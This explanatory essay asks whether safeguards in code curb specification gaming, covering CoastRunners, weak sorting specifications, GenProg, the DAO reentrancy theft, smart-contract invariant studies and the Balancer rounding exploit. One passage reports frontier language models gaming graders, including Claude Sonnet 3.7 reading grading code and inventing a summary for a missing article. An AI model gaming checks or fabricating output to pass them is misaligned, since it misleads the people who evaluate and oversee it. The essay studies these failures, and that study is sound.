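# Can safeguards in code reduce specification gaming in autonomous systems that act on formal rules?

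## What specification gaming is and what safeguards in code can do

Specification gaming is behaviour that meets the literal terms of a rule or objective while defeating its purpose. For example, a student who copies a classmate's homework gets the mark without learning the material. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues draw this comparison in *Specification gaming* (2020), by which time they had collected around 60 examples from artificial intelligence. The problem is most serious where a machine acts on formal rules and no person approves each step, such as a program that pays out money when certain conditions hold, a controller that decides when a vehicle may brake, or a software agent that learns to raise a score. Engineers have several ways to tighten such rules and enforce them in code. How much that helps depends on where the rules failed to match what the designers wanted.

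The best-known case is a boat race. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a reinforcement-learning agent, a program that learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible, playing the video game CoastRunners. Most people think the goal of the game is to finish quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course. The researchers assumed that a high score would mean a well-run race. Instead, the agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing each lap to arrive just as they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track, but its average score was still 20 percent higher than that of human players.

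The learning software was working correctly. The score was a *proxy reward*, a measurable quantity that stands in for the true goal during training, and the agent had found a way to get a lot of it. Krakovna and colleagues attribute the failure to reward shaping, the practice of rewarding an agent for steps along the way so that it has more to learn from than the final outcome. Shaping can change which behaviour scores best. "Potential-based" shaping avoids this by giving every situation a fixed value and making the reward for moving between two situations the difference between their values, leaving aside any discount for delay. A boat that goes in a circle then ends with the value it started with, so the rewards around the loop add up to zero. In CoastRunners, by contrast, the boat could earn points from the same targets on every lap.

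Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, count an action as specification gaming if developers or users did not intend it and it scores highly on the evaluation function. A boat that crashes and scores badly has failed, but it has not gamed the specification. An unexpected move that the designers welcome is not gaming either. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of Move 37, which surprised human experts when the Go program AlphaGo played it against Lee Sedol. Krakovna and colleagues put welcome and unwelcome surprises on one spectrum and admit that they have no objective way to tell them apart. Because the first condition depends on what people intended, code cannot test for gaming itself, only for conditions that somebody has written down.

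### Three gaps, and the one a proof can close

A *specification* is a precise statement of what a system must or must not do. It may fail to capture what the designers intended, or the running code may not satisfy it.

The *implementation gap* is the difference between what the code does and what its specification requires. For example, the specification might set a fee of 2 percent, but the program charges 20 because somebody misplaced a decimal point. The *specification gap* is the difference between what the specification requires and what the designers meant. The boat race is an example, since the game counted targets exactly as its programmers had arranged. The *environment gap* is the difference between the world that the specification assumes and the world in which the system acts. In a hypothetical case from Krakovna and colleagues, a traffic-routing system assumes that the road infrastructure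 has no software bugs. Designers can make such an assumption without stating it, probably because the detail never occurred to them.

*Formal verification*, which is mathematical proof that code meets a specification in every case the model covers, can close the implementation gap. The proof still depends on things such as the hardware, the proof tools and the stated assumptions, which together make up the *trusted base*. Formal verification cannot close the specification gap, because a proof relates one formal statement to another and intent is not a formal statement. A prover can show that a specification contradicts itself or fails to imply some further property, but somebody has to think of that property. Formal verification can partly address the environment gap. A proof can include a mathematical description of the surroundings, such as the "world model" in *Towards Guaranteed Safe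 AI* (2024), and it then holds for any world that fits the description, but people have to check by observation whether the real world does.

Other writers draw these distinctions differently. In *Intent Formalization*, Lahiri (2026) uses "intent gap" for the whole distance from informal requirements to program behaviour, and argues that AI-written code widens it enormously. He proposes translating what users want into checkable specifications, which can be anything from a few tests to a full formal statement. According to Analytics India Magazine, DeepMind's researchers distinguish an ideal specification (the wishes), a design specification (the blueprint) and a revealed specification (the behaviour). A specification gap opens between the wishes and the blueprint. The gap between the blueprint and the behaviour resembles the implementation gap, but a learned system's behaviour is much harder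 to check against a blueprint because nobody wrote it line by line. In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) observe that classical assurance requires a thorough understanding of a system's internal design, which machine learning seems to make infeasible.

### A sorting program that passes by returning nothing

Even for a task as well understood as sorting a list of numbers, a program can be proved to meet its specification and still fail to do what was intended. Formal specifications of programs usually have two parts. A *precondition* states what must be true before the program runs, and a *postcondition* states what must be true afterwards. Dafny, a programming language with a built-in *prover* (software that finds or checks proofs), marks postconditions with the word `ensures`. According to Dafny's official guide, the advantage of a postcondition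 over a comment in the code is that the prover confirms the program has the stated property.

Suppose the designers write down the obvious requirement, that the output be in order:

```
precondition:   s is any finite list of integers
program:        r := Sort(s)
postcondition:  for all i, j with 0 ≤ i < j < length(r):  r[i] ≤ r[j]
```

A version of Sort can cheat by ignoring its input and returning the empty list. Dafny (2023) describes, in a tutorial on sorting, how a prover would proceed. The compiler turns the code and specification into one mathematical formula, and an automated theorem prover tries to prove it. If it succeeds, the code meets the specification for every input. For the cheating program, length(r) is 0, so the formula becomes: for every list s, and for all i and j with 0 ≤ i < j < 0, r[i] ≤ r[j]. No such i and j exist, so the formula is a theorem and the prover accepts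 the program. The proof correctly shows that, whatever list goes in, no two items come out in the wrong order.

This has happened outside the classroom. GenProg, a tool that repairs faulty programs by evolving patches, scores each candidate by the number of tests it passes. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) reports that when MIT Lincoln Labs tried GenProg on a faulty sorting program, it made the program always return an empty list. This passed because the tests checked only whether the output was in order, and an empty list counts as ordered. Tests sample only some inputs, and Bloomfield and Rushby hold that testing alone cannot justify very high confidence. A proof would cover every input, but a proof that the output is always in order would still have accepted this program.

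The missing condition has to connect the output to the input. It is tempting to patch only the cheat at hand, say by requiring that the output be as long as the input. That rules out the empty list. But Appel (2013), in *Insertion sort exercise*, has students overwrite the whole array with zeros and prove the result "sorted", and zeros keep the length. (The University of Washington's *Another classic mis-specification*, a lecture slide, does the same with a loop that writes 1, 2, 3 and so on.) Requiring the same set of values disposes of the zeros, yet a program that drops duplicates still passes, turning [2, 2, 1] into [1, 2]. What works is equality of *multisets*, collections in which order is irrelevant but each item counts as often as it occurs:

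```
added postcondition:  multiset(r) = multiset(s)
```

| Postcondition | Returns empty list | Returns zeros, same length | Sorts but drops duplicates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order only | passes | passes | passes |
| Order and same length | fails | passes | fails |
| Order and same set of values | fails | fails | passes |
| Order and same multiset | fails | fails | fails |

With the multiset condition, the formula for the empty-list program is true only if every input is empty. The list [2, 4, 1] is a counterexample, so the proof fails. A failed proof does not always mean the program is wrong, since provers sometimes need help, but here the counterexample shows that it is.

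*Certification of Bilateral Patience Sort in Theorema and Rocq* (2026) defines sorting for the proof assistant Rocq in the same two halves: the output is a permutation of the input, and it is in increasing order. For plain numbers, each input has exactly one output that satisfies both halves. Rocq also requires every function to be total, meaning that it returns a result for every input, so a program cannot avoid the requirements by never returning an answer. GenProg did roughly that when researchers limited the processor time a program could use. It produced programs that slept forever, because sleeping uses no processor time. Designers may still want more than the two halves require. Someone who sorts customer records by surname, for example, may want customers with the same surname to stay in their original order. Neither half limits how long the program takes, either.

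A correct sorting program needs help to pass the prover, because loops are hard for provers to handle. The programmer supplies an *invariant*, a condition that must hold at a stated point in every run, here on each pass through the loop. Selection sort repeatedly moves the smallest remaining item to the front, so natural invariants are that the finished part is in order and that the array still holds the items it started with.

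Dafny's tutorial gives both conditions, but it also inadvertently shows how easily a specification can be wrong. Its definition of "ordered from position *left* to position *right*" requires a[i−1] ≤ a[i] for every i that satisfies 0 < left ≤ i < right. Its postcondition then applies the definition with left equal to 0. Since 0 < 0 is false, no i qualifies, and the condition holds for every array, sorted or not. A method that did nothing would meet the tutorial's full specification, since it would preserve the values too. The tutorial's program does sort, but the proof does not show it. One clue to the error is that verification still succeeds when the invariant about order is deleted, which the tutorial presents as a sign of how effective the automation is. With a meaningful condition, the deletion should have broken the proof, because the invariants are nearly all the information the prover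 has about what a loop has done.

Appel's exercise suggests a defence that takes little effort: write the cheat on purpose and check whether the prover accepts it. *VeriEquivBench* (2025) documents several *weak specifications*, ones that unwanted programs can also satisfy, in a published set of Dafny programs. For instance, the specification of a method named FindFirstOccurrence requires it to return a position that holds the target value, but not necessarily the first such position.

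In all these cases the missing rule is short, and a careful person could have written it beforehand. Physical tasks are harder to specify. Krakovna and colleagues describe an agent whose designers wanted a red Lego block on top of a blue one and rewarded the height of the red block's bottom face. The agent flipped the red block over instead of stacking it. A fuller specification would also require the red block's top face to be above its bottom face, and the bottom face to line up with the top of the blue block, but designers can easily forget one of these conditions.

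### Kinds of safeguard

Proof happens before deployment, but other safeguards act while the system runs. A small *smart contract*, a program on a blockchain that holds and moves assets by its own rules, contains several of them. Tolmach, Li and colleagues reproduce its code in *A Survey of Smart Contract Formal Specification and Verification*. It is an escrow contract for a buyer and a seller who do not trust each other. The seller opens the sale by depositing twice the price, and a buyer who wants to proceed must deposit the same amount.

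The contract halves the deposit to calculate the price, then tests whether twice the price equals the deposit. Whole-number division discards remainders, so an odd deposit fails the test and the transaction stops. This test is a *run-time check*, which is code that tests a condition during execution and stops the action if the condition fails. A run-time check doesn't require a proof about every possible run because it tests the run in progress. *Shields* apply a similar idea to trained systems by blocking or replacing a learning agent's action when it would break a safety rule.

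A *limit on permissions* restricts who may do what, whatever their reasons, and programmers can write one without defining a good outcome. For example, only the seller may call the contract's abort function. Such a limit could also help in GenProg. In some experiments, the score measured how closely a program's output matched target files, and perfect scores suddenly appeared across the population. One evolved program had deleted the target files, and the test gave every program full marks when the files were missing. The researchers could repair the scoring or, more simply, deny candidate programs permission to delete files.

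The abort function is a small example of the *powers to pause or amend*, which let people halt a system or change its rules after deployment. These powers are the best hope against a problem nobody foresaw, if someone notices it in time, but everyone else has to trust whoever holds them. In the escrow contract, abort pays the entire balance to the seller, so the code allows it only before a buyer has committed. Otherwise, the seller could abort after the buyer commits and take both deposits.

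Checks can also be gamed. Lehman and colleagues describe how Charles Ofria, who studies evolving computer programs, tried to stop his digital organisms from copying themselves any faster. His system measured each new mutant in an isolated test environment and eliminated it if it copied itself faster than its parent. Copying rates still rose, because the test environment always supplied the same inputs and evolution favoured organisms that stopped copying when those inputs appeared. Ofria randomised the inputs, but organisms evolved that only sometimes performed the tasks that sped up copying, so some of them passed the test. After both versions of the check had failed, he solved the problem by tracking copying rates along each lineage and eliminating, in real time, any organism about to outpace its ancestors.

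### Three sources of trouble

A gap in the rules may lie unnoticed for years. What finally exposes it varies, and so does the defence that makes sense.

The usual worry with smart contracts is that an outsider will read the rules and look for a profitable move the designers did not foresee, as in the theft from the DAO, an investment fund that ran on a blockchain. The contract executes any valid instruction it receives and does not itself search for such moves.

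In the boat race, the system itself searches for loopholes, because training favours whatever scores well. Krakovna and colleagues note that a very good learning algorithm may find an intricate loophole that a poorer one would miss, so correct specification matters more as algorithms improve. Results from recent language models partly support this. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues tested frontier models in eight settings where gaming was possible. In one, the models had to summarise a set of articles, but one file was empty, and they knew that the grader would check little more than format. Claude Sonnet 3.7 read the grading code and made up a summary of the missing article. Every frontier model gamed at least some of the time in most of the settings. In four pairs of open models, the version with additional reinforcement-learning training on reasoning gamed 32 to 170 percent more often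 than its predecessor. Explicit instructions not to exploit the environment lowered the rate substantially, but not to zero. Several of these models date from 2025, so the rates are weak evidence about the newest models, but the effect of training is more likely to hold.

A system can also fail without anyone exploiting it, when one of the designers' assumptions turns out to be false. Suppose an escrow contract releases the deposits once the buyer confirms delivery, but the buyer loses the key to the account when it is too late for the seller to abort. The code has met its specification, but the deposits are stuck because the designers assumed that people keep their keys.

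Because of these differences, a fault's rarity protects a system fairly well against accidents but rather badly against search. If a program misbehaves on one input in a trillion and inputs arrive by chance, the fault may never show. But an outsider who can make money from the fault will look for that input, and a learning system may drift towards it if the reward there is high.

### Why smart contracts make a useful test

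Smart contracts offer unusually clear evidence on how far safeguards in code can go. Their rules are public, so after a loss investigators can ask whether the code departed from its specification or whether the specification allowed the loss. Transactions that meet the code's conditions execute automatically, without anyone checking whether the result is what the designers intended. Losses are measured in currency, which makes them easier to count than the harm from a badly specified chatbot. The evidence on the designers' intent is weaker. Tolmach and colleagues, who collected 202 papers from 2014 to 2020, report that the vast majority of smart contracts lack any formal specification. Investigators therefore often have to reconstruct that intent after a loss, from people with a stake in the answer.

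## The DAO theft and the checks that would have stopped later ones

The DAO was an investment fund that ran as a smart contract on the Ethereum blockchain. According to Brave New Coin's *SEC looks into token sales; ICOs subject to US security laws*, investors bought about 1.15 billion of its tokens in the spring of 2016. They paid about 12 million ether, Ethereum's currency, then worth roughly $150 million. On 17 June 2016 an attacker began to drain the fund. BitMEX's *Revisiting "The DAO"* puts the amount taken at about 3.6 million ether, nearly a third of the total, and Morris (2016), in *Blockchain-based Venture Capital Fund Hacked for $60 Million*, valued it at more than $60 million. The attacker took the ether by calling a function that any token holder could call, without stealing a password or key.

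### How the fund paid out the same share many times

A token holder who wanted to leave could "split" from the fund, much as a company spins off a subsidiary. The split moved the holder's share of the ether into a new "child" fund that ran the same code. Daian (2016), in *Analysis of the DAO exploit*, reproduces the function. Its important steps, simplified, ran in this order:

```
split(holder):
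  1. share := balance[holder] × (fund's ether at the split) / (all tokens at the split)
  2. move share into the child fund
  3. pay the holder any reward due      (this runs the recipient's code)
  4. balance[holder] := 0
```

An Ethereum account can belong to a person or to a program, and a payment to a program can run its code. The attacker made a program the recipient of the payment in step 3, and its code called the split function again before the first call reached step 4, so the balance still showed the full holding. If the holding was worth 100 ether, the second call moved another 100 ether into the child fund and reached step 3 again, where the recipient's code could make a third call. Ten nested calls would move 1,000 ether on a claim of 100. The share did not fall as the fund shrank, because the formula used totals recorded when the split was set up. Programmers call the flaw *reentrancy*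 because outside code re-enters a function that has not finished.

Ethereum limits how deeply calls can nest, which would have held the attacker to roughly thirty times the proper share. The attacker avoided this limit by transferring the tokens to a second account during the innermost call. Step 4 then set the balance of an already empty account to zero, so the attacker could use the same tokens to repeat the theft.

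A short repair would have prevented the theft. The function could have calculated the payment, set the balance to zero and only then sent the money, so that a second call would pay nothing. Alternatively, the programmer could have added a lock, a stored value that the function sets to "true" on entry and "false" on exit, and a run-time check that blocks entry while the value is "true". The lock has to cover every function that changes a balance, including the transfer function that the attacker used between rounds.

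Daian points out that the DAO's developers had already noticed the pattern and fixed it in the function that pays rewards, as part of a planned update. The updated function recorded a reward as paid before sending it, so a repeated call would not pay it again. However, the repeated call would still send a payment of zero, which also runs the recipient's code, so the attacker could still have re-entered the split function. A reviewer who read either function alone could easily have thought it safe.

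The rule that the DAO needed was available before the theft. *Thoughts on The DAO Hack* (Hacking Distributed, 2016) mentions a security audit of Ethereum and a recent blog post that had both described reentrancy. A week before the theft, *Smart Contract Security* (Reitwiessner, 2016) warned users of Solidity, Ethereum's main programming language, that some patterns first recommended as best practice had turned out to be harmful. But these general warnings were not a specification. If somebody had written down that a split may never move more than the holder's share, a prover could have shown that the code broke the rule, and the theft would have been a clear case of an implementation gap. Without such a statement, the code was the only formal account of what a split should do.

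### A reversal by human decision

According to a statement that Morris attributes to the DAO hacker, the ether had been "claimed legally through the terms of a smart contract" and taking it back would amount to seizure.

Ethereum's users had time to respond because a new child fund could not pay anything out in its first weeks, a rule unrelated to reentrancy. On the day of the theft, Vitalik Buterin, one of Ethereum's creators, announced that the attacker would have to wait about 27 days. *CRITICAL UPDATE Re* (Buterin, 2016) also described a proposed software change that would have made the network reject any transaction that reduced the balance of the DAO or its children. This would have frozen the ether without returning it. Ethereum eventually adopted a *hard fork*, a change to the network's rules that older software does not accept. As LexBlog explains, the fork moved all the diverted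 ether to a recovery address, and token holders who adopted the fork could exchange their tokens for ether without loss.

The Block's *Here's how Ethereum's governance was reshaped after The DAO attack* describes the fork as a decision by Ethereum's "social layer", meaning the people who uphold the network and set its priorities. They did not all agree, and Junion (2021) explains in *The DAO hack* how the dispute led to a separate blockchain, Ethereum Classic.

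The waiting period was a crude safeguard. It delayed honest holders as much as thieves, so its programmers did not have to define theft. But it kept the thief from withdrawing the money until people could decide what to do. Few contracts can rely on such a rescue, because changing the ledger takes agreement across a whole network. On the day of the theft, Buterin advised programmers to avoid putting more than about $10 million into most contracts until they had more experience and better tools.

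### Buterin's argument about intent

Two days later Buterin (2016), in *Thinking About Smart Contract Security*, argued that theft from a smart contract is by definition a difference between implementation and intent. If a contract does exactly what the people behind it intended, a supposed theft is a donation, and a supposed loss is money that somebody chose to burn. According to EtherWorld's *Vitalik’s New Take on Security & Human Intent*, he has since extended the idea to security in general, which he sees as closing the gap between what a system does and what its user intends.

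This difference includes both the specification gap and the implementation gap. Buterin thinks the specification gap will never go away, because people's values are so numerous and complicated that any attempt to write them all down will miss a corner case. He takes this point from AI safety research, where the standard example is a superintelligent system that is told to cure cancer and does so by killing everyone. If it is also told not to kill, it freezes everyone instead.

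Contracts have a milder version of the problem. A rule that nobody should be able to take 10,000 ether from the fund would also block an approved payment of 10,000 ether for useful work. The rule therefore needs an exception for approved payments, and the exception needs a test of whether anyone manipulated the approval. Buterin writes that in some cases the list of fairness claims would be so long that it might itself have a bug.

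The definition seems right to me as a description of what people mean by theft, but it doesn't settle whose intent counts.

The attacker's statement depends on this question because it treats the published code as the agreement. Buterin's catalogue of contract failures includes some weaknesses in the DAO's voting rules that people could not agree to call bugs.

He still thinks safeguards can help, because many of the failures he lists raise no deep question about fairness. A contract called Rubixi failed because of a mix-up of names, and a language that let only a contract's creator start out as its owner would have prevented the failure. A prover can also establish narrow promises, such as that anyone who sends in one kind of token will get either the agreed amount of another or a full refund. Waiting periods and expiry dates then limit the harm from any remaining bugs. He hesitates over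 a general ban on reentrancy, though, because he expects it to create new surprises.

Buterin developed the comparison with AI in a second essay, in July 2016. The essay is about *cryptoeconomics*, the design of systems that use cryptography and financial incentives to get strangers to follow a protocol. He argues that this field and AI safety both try to control something complex and clever with something simple and inflexible. In his deliberately rough figures, AI safety is about agents with an IQ of 150 trying to control agents with an IQ of 6,000, and cryptoeconomics is about agents with an IQ of 5 trying to control agents with an IQ of 150. The DAO is one of his examples, because its developers intended the split function for a specific use but the code allowed another.

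He suggests modest remedies. He thinks nobody can prove "honesty" in general, but a prover could show that a certain action always takes at least seven days, or that a fund's curators can block it for 48 hours. The curators would have enough power to rescue the fund from an attack but too little to do serious damage themselves. He likens this to research on AI systems that people can safely interrupt. The comparison has a weak point, since the DAO's investors were stuck with a simple, fixed rule in a published contract that was hard to change, whereas developers can retrain an AI system or revise its objective.

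### Invariants written by people who knew the attack

The lock that would have saved the DAO is an invariant that the contract checks as it runs. In *Smart Contract Invariants Protect Against Cybercriminals*, Bobadilla, Afrin and colleagues (2026) asked how many later thefts such checks could have stopped. They started with DeFiHackLabs, a public collection of 871 attacks, each with code that reproduces it, and kept the 359 on Ethereum between July 2017 and June 2026. For each contract they studied, two researchers independently spent up to eight hours writing an invariant, using the source code, published accounts of the theft and the code that reproduced it. They ended up with 28 exploits, each paired with an invariant.

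Most of these invariants fit on one line. The largest reported loss, about $900 million, came from a token called BeautyChain, which had a function for paying the same amount to several recipients. The function multiplied the amount by the number of recipients and checked that the sender could afford the total. Ethereum's whole numbers run up to 2²⁵⁶ − 1, and the function didn't check whether the multiplication exceeded that limit, so larger totals started again from 0. Two payments of 2²⁵⁵ therefore totaled 0, and the check passed regardless of the sender's balance. The added invariant limits the amount to 2²⁵⁶ − 1 divided by the number of recipients.

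The invariants blocked both the original attack transaction and the published reproduction in all 28 contracts. The researchers acknowledge that this result follows from their procedure, because they accepted an invariant only if it blocked the attack. They could not write a working invariant for another 25 attacks, which they attribute to the time limit and their limited knowledge of the contracts. If those were all the attempts, people who already knew the attack succeeded in 28 of 53 cases, or about half. The paper reports no attempt on the remaining 306.

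Of the 28 invariants, eight limit prices or the terms of a trade, six protect the contract's ledger, and only three are reentrancy locks like the one the DAO needed. The reported losses total $1.07 billion, but similar arithmetic faults in BeautyChain and another token account for about 97 percent of that.

An invariant that rejected every transaction would block every attack, so the researchers also measured the effect on ordinary users. They replayed 108,637 transactions from before the attacks. For each one, they reconstructed the state of Ethereum just before the transaction, swapped in the contract with the invariant, and compared the outcome, internal calls and stored values with a replay of the unmodified contract. The invariant left 98.3 percent unchanged and altered 1.4 percent. The other 0.3 percent were inconclusive because the replay of the unmodified contract did not match what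 had happened on the blockchain.

The results behind this average vary widely between contracts. BeautyChain and a token called grok account for 100,799 of the replays, nearly 93 percent, and the invariants changed only four of those. They changed 1,522 of the other 7,838 replays, or 19 percent.

Some of these changes are welcome. At a token called APEMAGA, all ten affected transactions were earlier attacks of the same kind. But at Yearn, an investment service, the invariant let only the governing account call one function. This changed 88 of 93 past transactions, and all 88 were routine calls from a bot that serviced the fund on a schedule. At Inverse Finance, a lending service, the invariant required a price to stay within 10 percent of a reference value, and it changed 41 of 49 transactions during ordinary market movements. The researchers judged their own invariants too strict for five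 contracts, which accounted for 969 affected transactions, nearly two thirds of all the changes.

Nimbus, an exchange, is harder to judge. The invariant there changed 466 of 862 past transactions, mostly by ordinary traders whose trades broke a pricing rule that the exchange was supposed to enforce but didn't. Bobadilla and colleagues count the refusals as correct. The traders might disagree, which again raises the question of whose intent counts.

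Automatic tools did much worse than people. The researchers tested three: InvCon and InvCon+, which infer invariants from past transactions, and FLAMES, a language model trained on checks from other contracts. FLAMES recovered 2 of the 28 human-written invariants, and the other two tools recovered none. The scoring counted only matches with the human-written invariants, so it may have missed different ones that would also have stopped the attacks. But one of the two matches was the Inverse Finance price rule, which would have disrupted most past use of the function it applied to.

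### Invariants learned from past transactions

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Demystifying Invariant Effectiveness for Securing Smart Contracts (Extended Version)*, relied less on knowledge of the attack. They studied 27 exploits from 2020 to 2022, each of which cost more than $300,000, and the 42 contracts exploited. They collected 23 rule templates with blanks to fill in, such as "no withdrawal may exceed ___". Their tool, Trace2Inv, turned these templates into rules called invariants by filling in the blanks from 70 percent of each contract's past transactions, often with the largest value it found. They tested the invariants on the other 30 percent and on the attack. Such an invariant describes a contract's normal past activity, so it works if thefts look abnormal.

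Safeguards in code often reduce specification gaming. In October 2020, for example, an attacker took about $33.8 million from Harvest Finance, an investment service, by distorting a market price that its contracts relied on. The attack was the first transaction in the contract's history to call the withdrawal function from another program instead of a user's own account. It also withdrew more money and used more *gas* (Ethereum's measure of computation) than any earlier transaction. A rule against calls from programs would have blocked the theft without affecting any earlier user.

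No single template blocked more than 18 of the 27 exploits, so the researchers tried combinations. The combination that blocked the most refused any call that came from a program, used more gas than the learned limit, or fed a value above its learned limit into a payment. The combination with the fewest mistaken refusals also refused all calls from programs, but it refused other calls only if they both broke the limit on values and followed a deposit with a withdrawal in the same block, the batch of transactions that Ethereum adds to its ledger together.

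| | Source of the invariants | Exploits blocked | Legitimate transactions affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bobadilla and colleagues | People who knew the attack | 28 of 28, with no working invariant for 25 more | 969 of 108,637 (0.9%) |
| Chen and colleagues, most exploits blocked | Templates filled in from past transactions | 23 of 27 | 3.99% on average |
| Chen and colleagues, fewest mistaken refusals | Templates filled in from past transactions | 20 of 27 | 0.28% on average |

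The abstract of the 2024 study reports 23 blocked exploits and a rate of 0.28 percent in the same sentence, but no single combination achieved both. The percentages in the table are also not directly comparable. Bobadilla and colleagues pool all their transactions, so the busiest contracts affect the result most, while Chen and colleagues appear to average the rates of individual contracts. Averaging by contract raises the 0.9 percent figure to about 11 percent for the 22 contracts that had past transactions to replay.

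Chen and colleagues also considered how attackers would respond after reading the new rule, and found that the results varied a great deal between templates. A limit on the gas available at the start of a call blocked 18 exploits, but in 17 of those cases the attacker could have evaded it by changing the amount of gas sent with the call, and made a similar profit. For the combination that blocked 23 exploits, the researchers judged that only three of the attackers could have adapted and done as well as before.

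The simple reentrancy lock blocked just two of the 27. Some of the later attacks re-entered through a second contract, which a lock inside the first does not cover. Both of the best combinations depend on the rule against calls from programs, but Chen and colleagues expected a coming Ethereum upgrade to make that rule completely bypassable. That would be an environment gap, because the check would still run as written but would no longer separate users from programs on the upgraded network.

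### Hindsight, and a fairer test

People who write an invariant after a theft know which function the attacker used and what went wrong. Before the theft, they would have had to protect every function against attacks nobody had described. Some of the 28 invariants would still have been easy to think of in advance. JokInTheBox let users lock up tokens and withdraw them later, and the missing rule was that nobody may withdraw the same deposit twice. Others look more like reactions to a particular theft. One limits the surplus a caller can take from a trading pool to a tenth of the pool's reserves, and it is hard to see why a designer would have picked a tenth before the theft.

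Hindsight also affected the 2024 study, though less obviously. Trace2Inv learned its limits without seeing the attacks, but people chose the templates and combinations after the attacks had happened. The idea of limiting gas came from the Harvest theft, which is also one of the test cases. The researchers then tried every combination of four promising templates on the same 27 exploits and reported the best, so those results are probably partly due to luck. Two transactions that the method first seemed to have refused by mistake turned out to be real thefts, earlier than any reported against those two contracts, which suggests that it can catch attacks nobody has labelled.

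Both studies also include only contracts that were robbed. They leave out attacks that existing checks stopped, which makes checks look less useful than they are. They also leave out contracts that nobody has attacked, where an invariant can only do harm, by blocking honest users. The replays are limited too, because they repeat the original attack exactly, whereas a thief who met a new check would look for another way in.

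In a forward-looking test, engineers would write their invariants when a contract goes live, within a normal budget, and publish them before anyone knows of an attack. The test would follow every contract in the sample, attacked or not, and report the refusals for each one separately. It would also pay skilled people to try to get past the checks. Such a test would take years, but a quicker one is possible now. Of the 28 exploits that Bobadilla and colleagues collected, 20 happened after the period that Chen and colleagues studied. Somebody could apply the two winning combinations to those 20 without changing the templates. In five of the cases, though, the researchers found no earlier transactions that reached the vulnerable function, so a method that learns from past use would have had no data.

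## Balancer: proofs that held and a theft they did not prevent

The DAO had no formal specification for its code to break, but Balancer, an exchange that runs as a set of smart contracts, did. In 2022 a prover checked some of Balancer's pools against formal rules, and on 3 November 2025 a thief emptied pools of the same kind, taking more than $100 million. As far as the published accounts show, the proofs were sound, and the properties they established held throughout the theft.

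### How a pool sets its prices

Balancer keeps its assets in pools that hold two or more kinds of token. Anyone can swap one kind for another without finding a trading partner, because a formula sets the price. People who add assets to a pool receive *pool tokens*, which are shares in the pool.

The theft hit *stable pools*, which are for assets that trade close to one for one or at a known rate. *State Twins* (2026) gives their formula for any number of tokens. For two it becomes:

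```
4A(x + y) + D = 4A·D + D³ / (4xy)
```

Here x and y are the pool's balances, and the setting A controls how close the price stays to one for one. D measures the size of the pool and is x + y when the balances are equal. According to the security firm Neodyme, swaps on a similar exchange must keep D constant, apart from fees.

When a trader asks for some amount of y, the contract calculates how much x must come in to keep D unchanged. In a pool with 100 units of each token and A set to 100, D is 200. Ignoring fees, the first 50 units of y cost 50.2 units of x, but the price climbs steeply as y runs out. A trader who leaves 2 units of y in the pool pays 109.4 units of x in total, and one who leaves only 1 unit pays 121.1, so the extra unit of y costs almost 12 units of x.

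### What Certora proved in 2022

Certora, which makes a prover for smart contracts, worked on Balancer's stable pools from June to September 2022. Certora's *Stable Pool* (2022) covers the contract that the thief later drained and concludes that the code is "correct with respect to the formal rules" that Balancer and Certora had written. Certora's *Breaking Down the Balancer Hack* (2025) names two properties that it proved:

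```
1. all users' pool tokens together ≤ total supply of pool tokens
2. minting new pool tokens requires a corresponding rise in the pool's assets
```

Both properties are worth having, since a contract that broke either could issue shares not backed by assets. But neither restricts the price of a swap. A pool that gave away its assets in swaps would satisfy both, because an ordinary swap creates no pool tokens. The sorting program that returns an empty list passes for much the same reason.

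### How the thief made rounding pay

Some of these pools hold tokens that represent staked ether, which gain value against plain ether as they earn interest. Before applying the formula, the contract multiplies each amount by the token's exchange rate. The result is rarely a whole number, and the contract always rounded it down. It should have rounded up the amount a trader takes out, because rounding down makes the withdrawal look smaller than it is and the trader pays too little.

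Brener, Lo Buglio and colleagues (2025), of the security firm OpenZeppelin, give typical figures from the attack. The thief took 17 units from a balance of 18, at an exchange rate of about 1.058:

```
balance before:                 18 × 1.058 = 19.05, cut to 19
withdrawal:                     17 × 1.058 = 17.99, cut to 17
balance left, as calculated:    19 − 17 = 2
balance left, true value:        1 × 1.058 = 1.06
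```

Rounding 17.99 down to 17 is an error of over 5 percent, at the point where the formula is steepest. The thief paid as if 2 units would remain, but only about 1 did. If the contract had rounded the withdrawal up to 18, it would have calculated a remainder of 1. A unit is the smallest amount the contract can count, and a whole token contains 10¹⁸ of them. A withdrawal of 17 whole tokens also loses less than one unit to rounding, but out of about 18 quintillion.

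The programmers knew that the function rounded every amount in the same direction, and wrote in a comment beside it that "the impact of this rounding is expected to be minimal". One version of the comment added that no rounding error arises unless somebody overrides the function that supplies the multipliers. The rounding was safe at first because the multipliers only adjusted for different numbers of decimal places and left no fraction to drop. Brener and colleagues trace the fault to July 2021, when a new type of pool overrode the multiplier function to include exchange rates. The pool type that suffered most of the thefts followed in September.

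Rounding hardly matters in a full pool, so the thief first had to shrink the pools. Pool tokens were among the assets traders could swap, and Balancer let traders run many swaps in one transaction and settle the difference at the end. The thief could therefore spend pool tokens without owning any.

CertiK's *Balancer Incident Analysis* describes the theft from one pool, which held wstETH (a form of staked ether) and WETH (ordinary ether in token form). The thief swapped about 6,826 borrowed pool tokens for 4,271 wstETH and 1,977 WETH, leaving a ten-millionth of a token of each in the pool. The thief then exploited the rounding with a cycle of small swaps, repeated 25 times. The invariant D fell so far that about 11 wstETH and 13 WETH were enough to buy 6,846 pool tokens, which repaid the debt with 20 left over. The thief kept the other 4,260 wstETH and 1,964 WETH.

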